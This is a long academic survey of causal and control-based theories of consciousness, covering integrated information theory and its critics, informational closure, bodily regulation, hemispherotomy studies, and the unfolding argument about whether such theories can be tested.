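In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that some very simple systems would have enormous Φ. One is a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive. If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a large enough inactive grid would be more conscious than any human.

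Tononi accepts that such a grid would be conscious, and his colleagues connect this with the experience of space. Adjoining units in a grid are connected in a way that scattered units aren't, so groups of adjoining units contribute distinctions. These groups overlap and contain one another, as regions of the visual field do. On the theory, an inactive grid would therefore have an experience like that of empty space. This is still counterintuitive, but intuitions about people and animals may be a poor guide to inactive grids.

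Barrett and colleagues offer a more conciliatory reply. They think describing a state of consciousness requires several measures, such as the average Φ over time, how much the contents vary and how complex their structure is. The idle grid would have a high average Φ, but its experience would never change and would consist only of empty space, without even a sense of time. They conclude that the grid would be minimally conscious, however large it became.

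This reply makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but it departs from the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues say that it isn't clear what aspect of experience Φ captures. The reply also depends partly on the grid being idle. If outside signals kept changing the gates, the contents of its experience would vary, and their simplicity would be the only remaining reason to call its consciousness minimal. Barrett and colleagues admit that some people will find any consciousness in a grid implausible.

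### Whether Φ measures consciousness

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf make a broader objection in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021). They argue that Φ measures how effectively a network with varied parts transfers information throughout itself, which may be useful to a conscious brain without making it conscious. They say the theory's supporters mistake this property for consciousness, and so must attribute consciousness to electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks.

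Exclusion partly answers the objection. If each person in a social network has a higher φₛ than the network, the people are conscious and the network isn't. But a power grid contains no people, and exclusion would rule it out only if some smaller or larger overlapping system were more integrated. Barrett and colleagues accept that the theory implies some form of consciousness almost everywhere. They suggest calling the simplest forms "proto-consciousness", and argue that rival views also have implausible consequences, since nobody has explained how wholly unconscious matter comes to have experiences.

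These replies make the consequences easier to accept, but they don't show that Φ measures consciousness. The main argument that it does comes from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues hold that meeting the physical requirements is sufficient for consciousness because the axioms list everything essential to experience. This argument works only if each requirement captures its axiom completely. If causal integration is only part of what makes an experience unified, or is merely necessary for that unity, a power grid could meet every requirement without being conscious.

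Evidence from brains can't yet settle the matter, because nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. A system of six units can have up to 63 distinctions and, in principle, more than nine quintillion relations. Both numbers grow very quickly as units are added. A theorist would also have to repeat the calculation for every timescale and every way of dividing the brain into units, from molecules to whole regions.

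Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for brains, so more computing power would not be enough to calculate it. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, but at the levels of detail that scientists normally use to model brains, what happens next also depends on earlier states. They therefore describe PCI as a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation. Newton's laws approximate Einstein's for a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how large the error might be, but nobody can do this for PCI and Φ.

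They also distinguish a strong version of the theory from a weak one. The strong version identifies experience with the structure the formula describes, while the weak version says only that varied and integrated brain activity helps explain consciousness in particular circumstances. The PCI results support the weak version, but workspace theorists can arguably accommodate them too.

### Whether the causal pattern makes a difference

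John Barnden's objection in *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* applies to any theory on which a process is conscious only if its internal causes form the right pattern. Suppose a conscious process in a network of neurons ends in a state of activity that makes an arm move. Given the same conditions elsewhere in the body, any other process that ended in that state would have moved the arm in the same way, whether or not its causes formed the pattern the theory requires.

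Barnden concludes that we can explain what the process does to the rest of the organism without mentioning the pattern or the fact that the process is conscious. This makes it harder to explain why consciousness evolved, since natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects. He raises the same problem for workspace theory, where the states that a broadcast leaves behind produce the effects, and for higher-order theories that require a thought about a mental state to arise directly from that state. For example, Sally's belief that she hopes to be rich would affect her behaviour in the same way whether it arose directly from the hope or she inferred it from her habit of buying lottery tickets.

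Barnden presents this as a challenge, not a refutation, and suggests some replies: a global workspace might combine information with fewer resources than an unconscious alternative, or conscious mechanisms might be easier for evolution to produce and preserve. These replies seem promising, because a pattern can be replaceable in principle and still explain how a particular animal works. Similarly, gears explain why a mechanical watch keeps time, even though a quartz crystal could replace them. The replies are less helpful for Hanson and Walker's pairs, in which the version with feedback uses no fewer states, although evolution might still find one version easier to build.

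Barnden's own answer is "meta-causation", in which one event's causing another can itself have effects. The pattern of causes in a conscious process could then influence behaviour directly, in addition to the states it produces. This would meet the challenge, but it requires a kind of causation that standard accounts of neurons don't include. Albantakis and colleagues instead hold that only what exists for itself truly causes anything, so a conscious person causes her willed actions and her neurons do not. That reply will persuade only those who already accept the theory's account of existence.

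Even if one of these replies explains why conscious organisms evolved, a spoken report is also an effect, and a system with different wiring could in principle produce the same report. This possibility is the starting point for the unfolding argument against testing causal theories by what subjects say.

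## Loop closure and control

Proponents of recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory look for loops inside a system. Other theorists look at loops that pass through the body and its surroundings, or at how a living thing keeps itself going. Writers use "closure" for all of these, in at least four senses, and a system can have one kind of closure without the others.

### Four kinds of closure

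The ring of lights has closure through internal feedback because its parts act on one another. Closure through the world requires a system's actions to change what it later senses. A toy car that steers away from light has this kind of closure with only a one-way path from its sensor to its wheels, because its movement changes how much light reaches the sensor.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-production autopoiesis. A cell's membrane holds its chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals build and repair the membrane. Food and energy still come from outside. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen similarly called organisms closed to efficient causation, meaning that an organism itself produces whatever makes its parts. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, connects self-production with the mind because a system that falls apart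 unless it keeps rebuilding itself has something at stake. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium in a way that petrol isn't good for a car.

Informational closure concerns prediction. Loosely, according to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), a system has it if one can describe the system without reference to its environment. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, make it the basis of a theory. They write Yₜ for the system's present state, Yₜ₊₁ for its next state and Eₜ for the present state of the environment. The flow of information into the system is then

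J = I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Yₜ).

This is the number of bits that knowing the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state, for someone who already knows its present state. If J is zero, the system is informationally closed. But a system that has nothing to do with its environment is closed too, so Chang and colleagues measure non-trivial informational closure:

NTIC = I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ) − I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Yₜ).

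The first term measures how much information the environment alone provides about the system's next state. NTIC is high when this term is large but the system's present state already contains the same information.

Suppose a lamp flashes every other second, and a device shows whether the lamp was lit one second earlier. An observer who doesn't know when the flashing started can predict the device's next state by looking at the lamp, which provides 1 bit of information. The device's present state would provide the same information, since its two states alternate, so the second term is 0 and NTIC is 1. If the lamp flashes at random instead, the device's present state no longer helps predict the next one, so the second term rises to 1 and NTIC falls to 0.

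A device that alternates by its own clockwork, and starts in time with the regular lamp, also has an NTIC of 1. It differs from the copying device only when someone interferes. If the lamp goes out, the copying device stops alternating and the clockwork device carries on. Chang and colleagues point out that informational closure does not imply any particular causal dependence, and they accept that some purely feedforward systems could be conscious. They think such cases are rare, because real senses are noisy and incomplete, so a system usually does better by modelling its environment than by copying it.

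| System | Internal feedback | Loop through the world | Self-production | Non-trivial informational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated ring of lights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simple thermostat with a heater | No | Yes | No | No, if the weather is unpredictable |
| Device that copies a regular lamp | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

*A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) distinguishes informational closure, which a system may have in one state and lack in another, from functional closure, which is a fixed property of the system.

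On Chang and colleagues' theory, a process is conscious if it has positive non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) and is also informationally closed to the finer physical detail beneath it. The process's level of consciousness is its amount of NTIC, and what it experiences is its state. The second condition explains why people are unaware of their individual neurons. A single neuron fires erratically, but the average activity of many neurons is steady enough to be predicted from its own past. Reflexes are unconscious on this theory because the stimulus determines what happens next and the system's own past contributes little. The theory doesn't yet settle where one conscious system ends and another begins, which Chang and colleagues count as a weakness. It allows several consciousnesses to coexist in one brain at different scales, which integrated information theory rules out.

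### The thermostat as a control loop

A loop through the world is not yet control. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound returns and grows into a howl, but nothing keeps it within bounds. A thermostat does control something. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is below 20 °C. Every ten minutes, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the temperature outside, and the heater adds 2 degrees if it is on:

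next temperature = T − 0.1 × (T − 10) + 2h,

where h is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off.

To test whether the loop is closed, someone can disable the heater for the first twenty minutes without touching the thermostat. The table gives the room temperature and the thermostat's switch position.

| Minutes | Left alone | Heater disabled for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0, on | 19.0, on |
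| 10 | 20.1, off | 18.1, on |
| 20 | 19.1, on | 17.3, on |
| 30 | 20.2, off | 18.6, on |
| 40 | 19.2, on | 19.7, on |
| 50 | 20.2, off | 20.7, off |

Interfering with the thermostat's output changed its later states, so its effects return to it. If the heater warmed the house next door instead, disabling the heater would not change the thermostat's sequence of switching. The temperature also recovers once the heater works again, because the switch responds to the room's current temperature. A heater on a timer could produce the pattern in the middle column, but it would not run longer after an interruption.

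### Selecting actions and regulating the body

Theorists who base consciousness on control usually require more than a closed loop. Björn Merker argued in 2007 that an animal has many needs and many possible targets but only one body, so it must continually decide what to do next. He located this selection in the upper brainstem, especially the midbrain, where information about targets, needs and possible movements comes together. The animal's own movements complicate the task, since the whole visual image shifts whenever the eyes move. In Merker's account, the brain compensates by maintaining a stable simulation of the body in its surroundings, and this simulation is conscious experience.

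Some of Merker's evidence comes from cats. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of the brain, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. When he then damaged part of the midbrain on the other side of the brain, they turned towards those objects again. The midbrain can evidently guide such movements without that part of the cortex. But the cats may have been like people with blindsight, who respond to things they deny seeing and whose midbrains are usually intact. Merker would have to explain why midbrain selection comes with visual experience in the cats but not in these people.

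Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry. Anil Seth proposes that the brain predicts interoceptive signals to keep them within bounds, and that emotions and the feeling of being a body are what this predictive control is like for the person. A difficulty for this proposal is that people don't feel most of the regulation that keeps them alive. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) calls the version by Seth and Manos Tsakiris a leading account of bodily experience, but distinguishes conscious from unconscious forms of such regulation.

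The neuropsychologist Mark Solms responds to the difficulty by proposing that feeling arises when an organism has several needs it cannot meet at once and no reliable routine for meeting them. People normally breathe without noticing. In a room filling with smoke, carbon dioxide builds up in a person's blood, and she feels a desperate need for air that takes priority over hunger or tiredness. She can use this feeling to judge how badly things are going while she works out what to do. Solms's account explains why some regulation would benefit from a signal that ranks needs. But a machine could rank its needs with numbers, so he still has to show that the ranking must be felt.

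Van Hateren (2019), in *A theory of consciousness*, starts from evolutionary fitness, an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. An organism in unfamiliar trouble can't know which change would help, but it can change more when it is doing badly and less when it is doing well. To do so it needs an internal estimate of its own fitness. Van Hateren conjectures that consciousness arises when the brain prepares to communicate parts of this estimate, to others or to itself, by working backwards from those parts. He doesn't think the estimate alone makes an organism conscious. In mammals, a loop between the thalamus and the cortex could do this preparation in two stages, with only the second being conscious. He calls the theory a draft proposal.

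*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) places the important loop inside the system. Its theory uses active inference, a framework in which organisms predict what they will sense, then revise the predictions or act to make them come true. The theory sets three conditions for consciousness. The system must simulate a world, which determines what it can know or act on. Inferences must compete to enter the simulation, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty get in. The results must then circulate through the whole system, so that the model of the world contains the knowledge that it exists. Laukkonen and colleagues call this last condition "epistemic depth" and distinguish it from self-consciousness. It resembles the higher-order theorists' requirement that a system represent its own states, but the knowledge belongs to the whole model and requires no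 separate thought about a mental state.

### Two preprints from 2026

*The Recurrent Causal-Process Theory of Consciousness*, known as UBCAT, is a preprint on Zenodo. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) accepted it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. According to ASSC's *Submissions* page, two raters review each submission using criteria that include relevance to the association's aims. Acceptance therefore does not mean specialists have endorsed the theory.

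UBCAT defines consciousness as a control regime, not as a reportable mental state. The regime begins when a system that must keep itself alive integrates interoceptive signals and thereby closes a loop through its environment. The theory distinguishes regulation that the environment influences from agency that works through the environment. Blood vessels in the skin that narrow in the cold are an example of the first, while a lizard that moves onto a warm rock is an example of the second, because it regulates its temperature by changing its relation to its surroundings. Whether newborns are conscious under UBCAT depends on this distinction.

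The proposal combines two of the four kinds of closure and adds biological constraints like those that interest Thompson and Seth. This combination is a definition, so it needs an independent argument that such a system has experiences. Without one, a critic could accept every observation about regulation and agency and still question whether the lizard feels warm.

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposes Causal Liability Theory in a preprint with a single author. The central idea is that a subject has to live with the consequences of what it does. Khadangi sets four conditions:

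1. The process continues through an unbroken physical chain from its earlier states to its later ones.
2. It settles for itself which of several alternatives to take.
3. What it settles now changes the conditions under which it settles something later.
4. Those consequences remain in the same causal history, and no copy takes them over.

A person who burns her hand meets all four. The burn changes what she can do and how she treats stoves. An exact duplicate of her would remember the burn but would not have made the choice that led to it.

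Khadangi makes two claims about such a process. The weaker is that the four conditions pick out which physical thing could be the subject of an experience. The stronger is that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for minimal consciousness, which Khadangi calls a conjecture that does not follow from the weaker. Someone could imagine a "liability zombie" that meets all four conditions and experiences nothing, but the theory simply rules out that possibility.

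Khadangi tested some of the distinctions on small language models, which produce text piece by piece. When Khadangi forced a model to take one or the other of its two most likely next pieces, the choice still made a difference to its internal states eight steps later. In 12 further trials, Khadangi saved a model's state, shut down the process and resumed from the saved state in a new one. The new process matched the original computation exactly. By the theory's rules, however, the shutdown had broken the physical chain, and the new process was not the heir of the old one.

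The result also exposes a weakness in the stronger claim, which implies that whether a system is conscious can depend on a break in its history that doesn't affect anything it later does. The break is also hard to define. Khadangi holds that a process can stop and resume without losing its identity if its state passes through the actual physical chain, but that it loses its identity if it restarts from a detached record. A saved file is a physical object with a physical history, so it isn't clear why it cannot be part of the chain. Khadangi says that the experiments concern only the weaker claim and provide no evidence that the models are conscious.

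### Thermostats, bacteria and minimal subjects

The thermostat meets the simplest definition of control, so anyone who thinks control alone is sufficient for consciousness must accept that thermostats are conscious. Merker and Solms can exclude it because it regulates one variable and never has to choose between needs. Van Hateren's theory excludes it because it has no estimate of its fitness, UBCAT because it has no interoception, and the beautiful loop because it has no world model. Chang and colleagues can exclude a thermostat driven by unpredictable weather, but by their definition the clockwork that keeps time with a lamp appears to have 1 bit of consciousness.

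*Resonant closure* (2026) makes a related proposal meant to avoid such cases. It requires a system to limit its net exchange of uncertainty with the environment, keep updating its predictions, and model its own predictive state. The clockwork does neither of the last two. On this proposal, closure is independent of Φ, so a system could be highly integrated without closure, or closed with little integration.

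Khadangi's reply about the thermostat is less convincing. Khadangi excludes it partly because its switching need not rebuild whatever produces its later switching. But disabling the heater did change the thermostat's later switching, by way of the room, and the third condition allows consequences to return through bodily states or available resources. The reply must therefore assume that the room is not part of the thermostat's body. Khadangi also points out that someone could replace the thermostat without interrupting any history stored inside it. That works for a simple switch, but a thermostat that learns a household's habits does store its history, and Khadangi accepts that continually learning controllers are harder to exclude.

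Bacteria are a more serious test because they have needs, and some swim towards food by comparing how much they detect now with how much they detected a few seconds ago. The theorists respond in different ways:

- **Seth** holds that consciousness may require life without all living things being conscious. As Khadangi notes, Seth also finds artificial consciousness more plausible the more brain-like or life-like a system becomes.
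- **Thompson** wrote in 2007 that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings but probably has no subjective experience, for which he thought a nervous system was necessary. He has since treated the sentience of all life as an open question.
- **Van Hateren** allows that many forms of life may estimate their own fitness, but reserves consciousness for those that prepare to communicate the estimate.
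- **Khadangi** accepts the consequence. A bacterium that robustly meets the four conditions is a minimal subject, without thought, language or anything like human suffering.

Khadangi refuses to add a complexity threshold just to exclude simple organisms. This is consistent, but it means that one human body could contain a great many subjects. If two regions of an organism would each still meet the conditions without the connections between them, the stronger claim counts them as two subjects even while they are connected. Khadangi concedes that strong independent evidence for a single subject in such a body would count against the theory.

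Whether bacteria are conscious under UBCAT depends on what counts as integrating interoceptive signals. A bacterium monitors its own chemistry and acts on its surroundings to stay alive. If that is enough, UBCAT implies that bacteria are conscious. If it isn't, UBCAT separates conscious from unconscious organisms mostly by how it defines "integration", and the loop between monitoring and action matters little.

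Bishop and Nasuto (2026) raise a different objection in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reviving an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and produces good answers without understanding any Chinese. Some critics replied that the man's program would understand if it ran inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera only sends in more symbols and the limbs only carry out instructions, so the man still understands nothing. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that a loop through the world can't turn computation into experience, and they look to metabolism and self-organisation instead.

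Searle's argument concerns understanding, and applying it to experience requires a further step. One can also object that the man is only a part of the robot, and a part needn't understand what the whole understands. Even so, the example is a problem for the view that a loop through the world is sufficient whatever is inside it, though not for the view that such a loop is only necessary.

### Experience without a loop through the world

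Dreams are the most familiar reason to doubt that an outside loop is necessary, since dreamers hardly act on their surroundings or respond to them. A control theorist can reply that the sleeping brain still regulates breathing, heartbeat and temperature, which keeps a loop through the body closed. This reply supports Seth's view more than UBCAT, which requires the loop to pass through the environment. UBCAT's supporters could say that the loop is needed to acquire the capacity for consciousness but not for every conscious moment, but this would weaken the claim that consciousness is the control regime itself.

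On the informational closure account, a dreaming process could have positive NTIC even though a dream about a beach contains little information about the bedroom, because Chang and colleagues allow the "environment" of a process to include other processes in the same brain. Integrated information theory does not need this allowance, because it counts only information within the system. *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024) criticises this restriction. It argues that perception is so specific because the environment supplies the detail, and that the false precision of a dream is disinformation. Integrated information theorists can answer that a dreamed red door may look as red and as detailed as a real one.

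Paralysis removes action but leaves the senses working. In the best-known cases, the paralysis is incomplete. SelfAwarePatterns (2020), a blog, describes patients who can communicate only by twitching an eyelid, but a twitch that brings a nurse still closes the loop. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare while they kept him breathing artificially. Afterwards he accurately described what had happened around him. A person can therefore be conscious for at least some minutes without being able to move voluntarily.

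Smith kept some control of his body, because his brain could still influence his heart and glands. He had also spent a lifetime acting on the world. Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested in 2008 that goal-directed thinking may fade in people who remain completely paralysed for a long time, because nothing they intend ever happens. They proposed this to explain why such patients failed to learn to communicate through brain signals. But the patients may have failed for other reasons, such as poor attention or damage to their senses, and losing goal-directed thought would not be the same as losing experience.

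Cutting both input and output would require isolating living brain tissue. *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (Farrow, 2020) describes how Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue could be conscious. They call the possible cases "islands of awareness". GIGA's letter in response, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, lists three candidates: brains kept alive outside the skull, neural organoids and surgically disconnected hemispheres.

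In a hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply but cut its connections to the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread. The disconnected cortex is alive and its neurons can still act on one another, but it receives nothing from the senses and can't move the body. The patient can't report any experience this cortex may have, because the speaking hemisphere has no access to it.

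*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports EEG recordings from ten children while awake, before and after this operation. The recordings were on average 20 months apart, according to Scientific American. After surgery, large waves slower than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex, and its EEG power shifted from fast to slow frequencies. Both changes are typical of deep sleep. According to the publisher's summary, in Scimex's *What happens to the part of the brain disconnected by epilepsy surgery?*, the findings are "suggestive of absent or reduced awareness" and the waves can persist for years.

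The caution is reasonable because slow waves make experience less likely but don't rule it out. People also dream in non-REM sleep, and researchers can wake them and ask. An isolated hemisphere can never answer, so researchers have to interpret its slow waves using what they learned from people who could.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues found, in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, that activity in the default-mode network survived in the disconnected hemispheres. This network is a set of brain areas that tend to be active together when people let their minds wander. Bauer and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so its survival removes one reason to deny that the hemispheres are conscious but gives little reason to conclude that they are. Similar patterns also persist in anaesthetised monkeys.

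If the isolated hemispheres are unconscious, the cause may be loss of arousal rather than loss of the loop through the world. The operation also cuts the pathways by which the brainstem keeps the cortex awake, and cortex without that input tends to produce slow waves whatever else it is connected to. A theorist who ties consciousness only to internal loops can therefore explain the recordings as well as a control theorist can.

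Chang and colleagues consider cutting a densely connected, conscious network in half. They expect integrated information theory to predict two consciousnesses, while their own theory might predict none, though they call this prediction premature. Hemispherotomy is an imperfect version of this experiment because disease has already damaged one half of the brain. But children who have this surgery remain awake and responsive through the other half, so a cut of this size evidently does not destroy consciousness on both sides. Khadangi's theory could count the isolated half as a second subject if its activity still shapes what it does next.

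An isolated hemisphere that still received activating signals from the brainstem would distinguish these views better. If its PCI were as high as in waking, integrated information theorists would have grounds to think it conscious, while anyone who thinks consciousness requires present control of a body or its surroundings would have to say it was not.

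## Can causal criteria be tested if report is the evidence?

Suppose surgeons replaced the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with an implant that contains no loops. The implant receives the same nerve signals as the tissue it replaces and sends out the same signals, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. She says that she loves the sound of the rain, just as she would have said before the operation. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use an example like this to ask what could ever show that she had stopped hearing. Their argument has four premises:

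1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these depend on what subjects report.
2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are still trying to find out how the brain gives rise to it.

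If a theorist accepts that the feedforward system may be conscious, then consciousness doesn't require loops. If she denies it, her only reason is the theory itself, since the feedforward system and the one with loops behave alike in every experiment. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal theories are either false or outside science.

The second premise is easiest to see for a network that updates in steps, since an engineer can replace its loops with a chain of copies, one for each step. The chain behaves exactly like the original until the copies run out, and because every experiment ends, the chain can be made long enough to last through it. (Doerig and colleagues rely on more general theorems, which show that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy.) But the chain may have to be enormous. If a brain of 86 billion neurons updated every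 millisecond, a chain that matched it for an hour would need 3.6 million copies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

Doerig and colleagues also describe how to raise a feedforward network's Φ as high as one likes without changing its behaviour. An engineer inserts a device with high Φ, such as one of Aaronson's grids, and then adds a feedforward network that undoes the device's effect on the signal. By choosing the device, the engineer could build a system that reports seeing a cat while integrated information theory implies that it is smelling ham.

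Doerig and colleagues argue that magnetic pulses or electrodes need not reveal the difference between a recurrent system and a feedforward one, because a pulse is just another input and both systems could respond to it in the same way.

Causal organisation may still be a good measure of consciousness in people. Recurrent wiring usually does more with fewer neurons, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will use a lot of it. Doerig and colleagues therefore expect recurrent wiring to vary with consciousness. They can accept that PCI works, and object only to treating causal organisation as the criterion for consciousness.

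### Two circuits for one tollbooth

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, reduce the problem to a small example. Their tollbooth, like Albantakis and colleagues', opens its gate after eight quarters and stores its eight internal states (A to H) in three on-off units, or bits. Two circuits can operate the tollbooth, and they use different patterns of bits for the same states.

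| Coins since the gate last opened | State | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | B | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | C | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | D | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | E | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | F | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | G | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | H | 100 | 111 |

The eighth coin returns both circuits to 000, the pattern that opens the gate.

In the circuit without feedback, the first bit flips with every coin. The second flips only if the first was 1, and the third only if the first two were both 1. Each bit's next value depends only on itself and the bits before it, so Φ is zero.

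In the other circuit, the first and second bits affect each other. The patterns 010 and 110 differ only in the first bit, but after the next coin the second bit is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The patterns 001 and 011 differ only in the second bit, and that difference changes the first bit's next value. Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in all eight states of this circuit.

Hanson and Walker ask where a scientist would look for evidence that only one of the two systems is conscious. If she judges by behaviour or by the sequence of abstract states, she has to judge them alike, and integrated information theory must be wrong about one of them. If she judges by the patterns of bits, the only difference is which pattern stands for which state. Nothing about experience suggests that this difference matters unless she already accepts the theory, in which case she would be using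 Φ as both the prediction and the evidence for it.

Someone who changes the circuits' internal states can still tell them apart. After two coins, both hold the pattern 010. If she switches the first bit on in each, both hold 110, which stands for one coin in the circuit with feedback and three coins in the other. The circuit with feedback now needs seven more coins to open the gate, and the other needs five. The test shows her which circuit has feedback, but not whether either is conscious.

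The example is less damaging to integrated information theory than Hanson and Walker suggest, because few people would infer anything about consciousness from a gate opening. It refutes the theory only if behaviour settles whether a system is conscious, which the theory's supporters deny.

### The substitution dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the problem has little to do with loops. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter applies it to data about a subject's internal workings, such as a brain scan, and predicts what she experiences. The experimenter also infers what she experiences from other evidence, usually her report. A conflict between the prediction and the inference counts against the theory.

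Suppose that internal data and reports are independent, so that any internal data could occur with any report. A woman says that she sees red, and the theory correctly predicts red from her scan. If the theory is informative, there are other internal data from which it would predict something incompatible, such as green or no experience at all. Because the data are independent, a system with those internal data could also say that it sees red. We would infer the same experience from its report as from the woman's, but the theory's prediction would be different, so the theory conflicts with at least one of the two reports. The same reasoning applies to every possible report, so either every inference from report is wrong or the theory is already false.

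A theorist could avoid this problem by making it impossible for prediction and inference to disagree. She might say, for example, that seeing red is being ready to report red. No experiment could then count against her, because the evidence that someone sees red is the same fact that her theory uses to predict it. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that theories of this kind are unfalsifiable. They have in mind behaviourism, but arguably also global workspace theory, at least if consciousness is just availability for report. Daniel Dennett said something close to this when he wrote that global accessibility is consciousness, rather than a cause of it.

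Theories that define consciousness by report are therefore no safer than causal ones. Their defenders can consistently answer that nobody tests a definition, but then the newborn's failure to report shows a lack of consciousness only because someone has decided to use the word that way.

No-report experiments don't avoid the dilemma, because Kleiner and Hoel count eye movements as data for inference too.

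Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, thinks the proof assumes too much. Changing a system's insides while keeping its report fixed refutes a theory only if the theory's prediction also changes, and often it won't. After seven coins, one tollbooth circuit holds 100 and the other holds 111, but both are in the abstract state H. A functionalist who cares only about the abstract state therefore predicts the same thing for both. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about global workspace theory by sketching a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, so that other processes can read them at any time.

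But if inputs and outputs alone determine the abstract states, as in Ganesh's examples, the functionalist's prediction depends entirely on behaviour. The functionalist may then have avoided substitution only by making her theory untestable.

However, a theory may be able to ignore differences of wiring and still be open to refutation. Hanson and Walker suggest a measure called group complexity, which researchers calculate after unfolding all of a circuit's feedback, so both tollbooths get the same value. The measure could still turn out to be wrong, because if it rose whenever people fell asleep, it would conflict with the usual inference that sleepers are less conscious. Hanson and Walker admit that it seems much too simple to capture experience, but it suggests that there may be more room between the two horns of the dilemma than there first appears to be.

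### Evidence from inside the brain

Kleiner has also replied directly to Doerig and colleagues. He argues that their premises would count against almost every theory of consciousness, and that the premise ruling out brain activity as evidence, which their argument needs, is unwarranted.

Researchers use brain signals as evidence about people who can't report, as Casarotto and colleagues did with PCI. Mckilliam's proposal goes further, since under it researchers could sometimes trust a well-understood mechanism over a report. So the fourth premise is too strict if it forbids researchers from treating brain activity as evidence. But they learned what these signals mean by studying human brains, and an unfolded brain would lack the mechanism that made the signals trustworthy. Dropping the premise lets a causal theorist test her theory on people, but it doesn't give her independent evidence that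 the unfolded brain is unconscious.

In his later thesis, *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) traces the difficulty to how theorists usually build their theories. They take neuroscientists' account of the brain as complete and then add a claim about which parts of it are conscious, without allowing consciousness to change anything in the account. If consciousness did affect how the brain works, an experiment might detect the effect. Barnden's meta-causation would be one way for consciousness to have such an effect.

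### What a report is worth

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun objected that the unfolding argument assumes behaviourism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they in effect added "except for consciousness" to the argument's claims, so that two systems with the same inputs and outputs would be indistinguishable in every respect except possibly consciousness. They also thought it fair to use what we know about a human's internal structure when comparing that human with a black box that gives the same answers.

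Niccolò Negro likewise defends starting from experience, with report helping to validate a theory in people although consciousness doesn't consist in report. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, makes the point by considering who can check a report. A healthy adult who says "I see red" knows from her own case that people like her say this when they see red. Nobody has that assurance about the system that replaces her. Playing a recording of her voice would produce the same words, but nobody would take them as evidence that the loudspeaker sees anything.

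The recording is easy to dismiss because it can't answer a new question. An unfolded brain could answer any question she could, so it's harder to dismiss. Even so, the same words can be good evidence from one source and poor evidence from another, so Doerig and colleagues need more than identical words to show that the evidence is equal.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that science needs measurements, and that experience can only be measured through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. Declaring one's own experience to be the ground truth doesn't provide any data. They add that integrated information theory undermines itself, because its axioms depend on reports about experience. If wiring can change what a system experiences without changing what it says, then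 experience has no influence on those reports, and they can't be trusted.

The first part of this rejoinder seems right about science as a shared enterprise. Each theorist may know her own experience directly, but she learns that others find the axioms obvious only from what they tell her. The charge of self-refutation is weaker. Someone could rig a thermometer to show 20 degrees in any weather, but heat would still affect ordinary thermometers. Similarly, the possibility of an unfolded brain that says "I see red" doesn't show that experience plays no part when a person says it. Supporters of the theory would still have to explain what part it plays, which is Barnden's challenge again.

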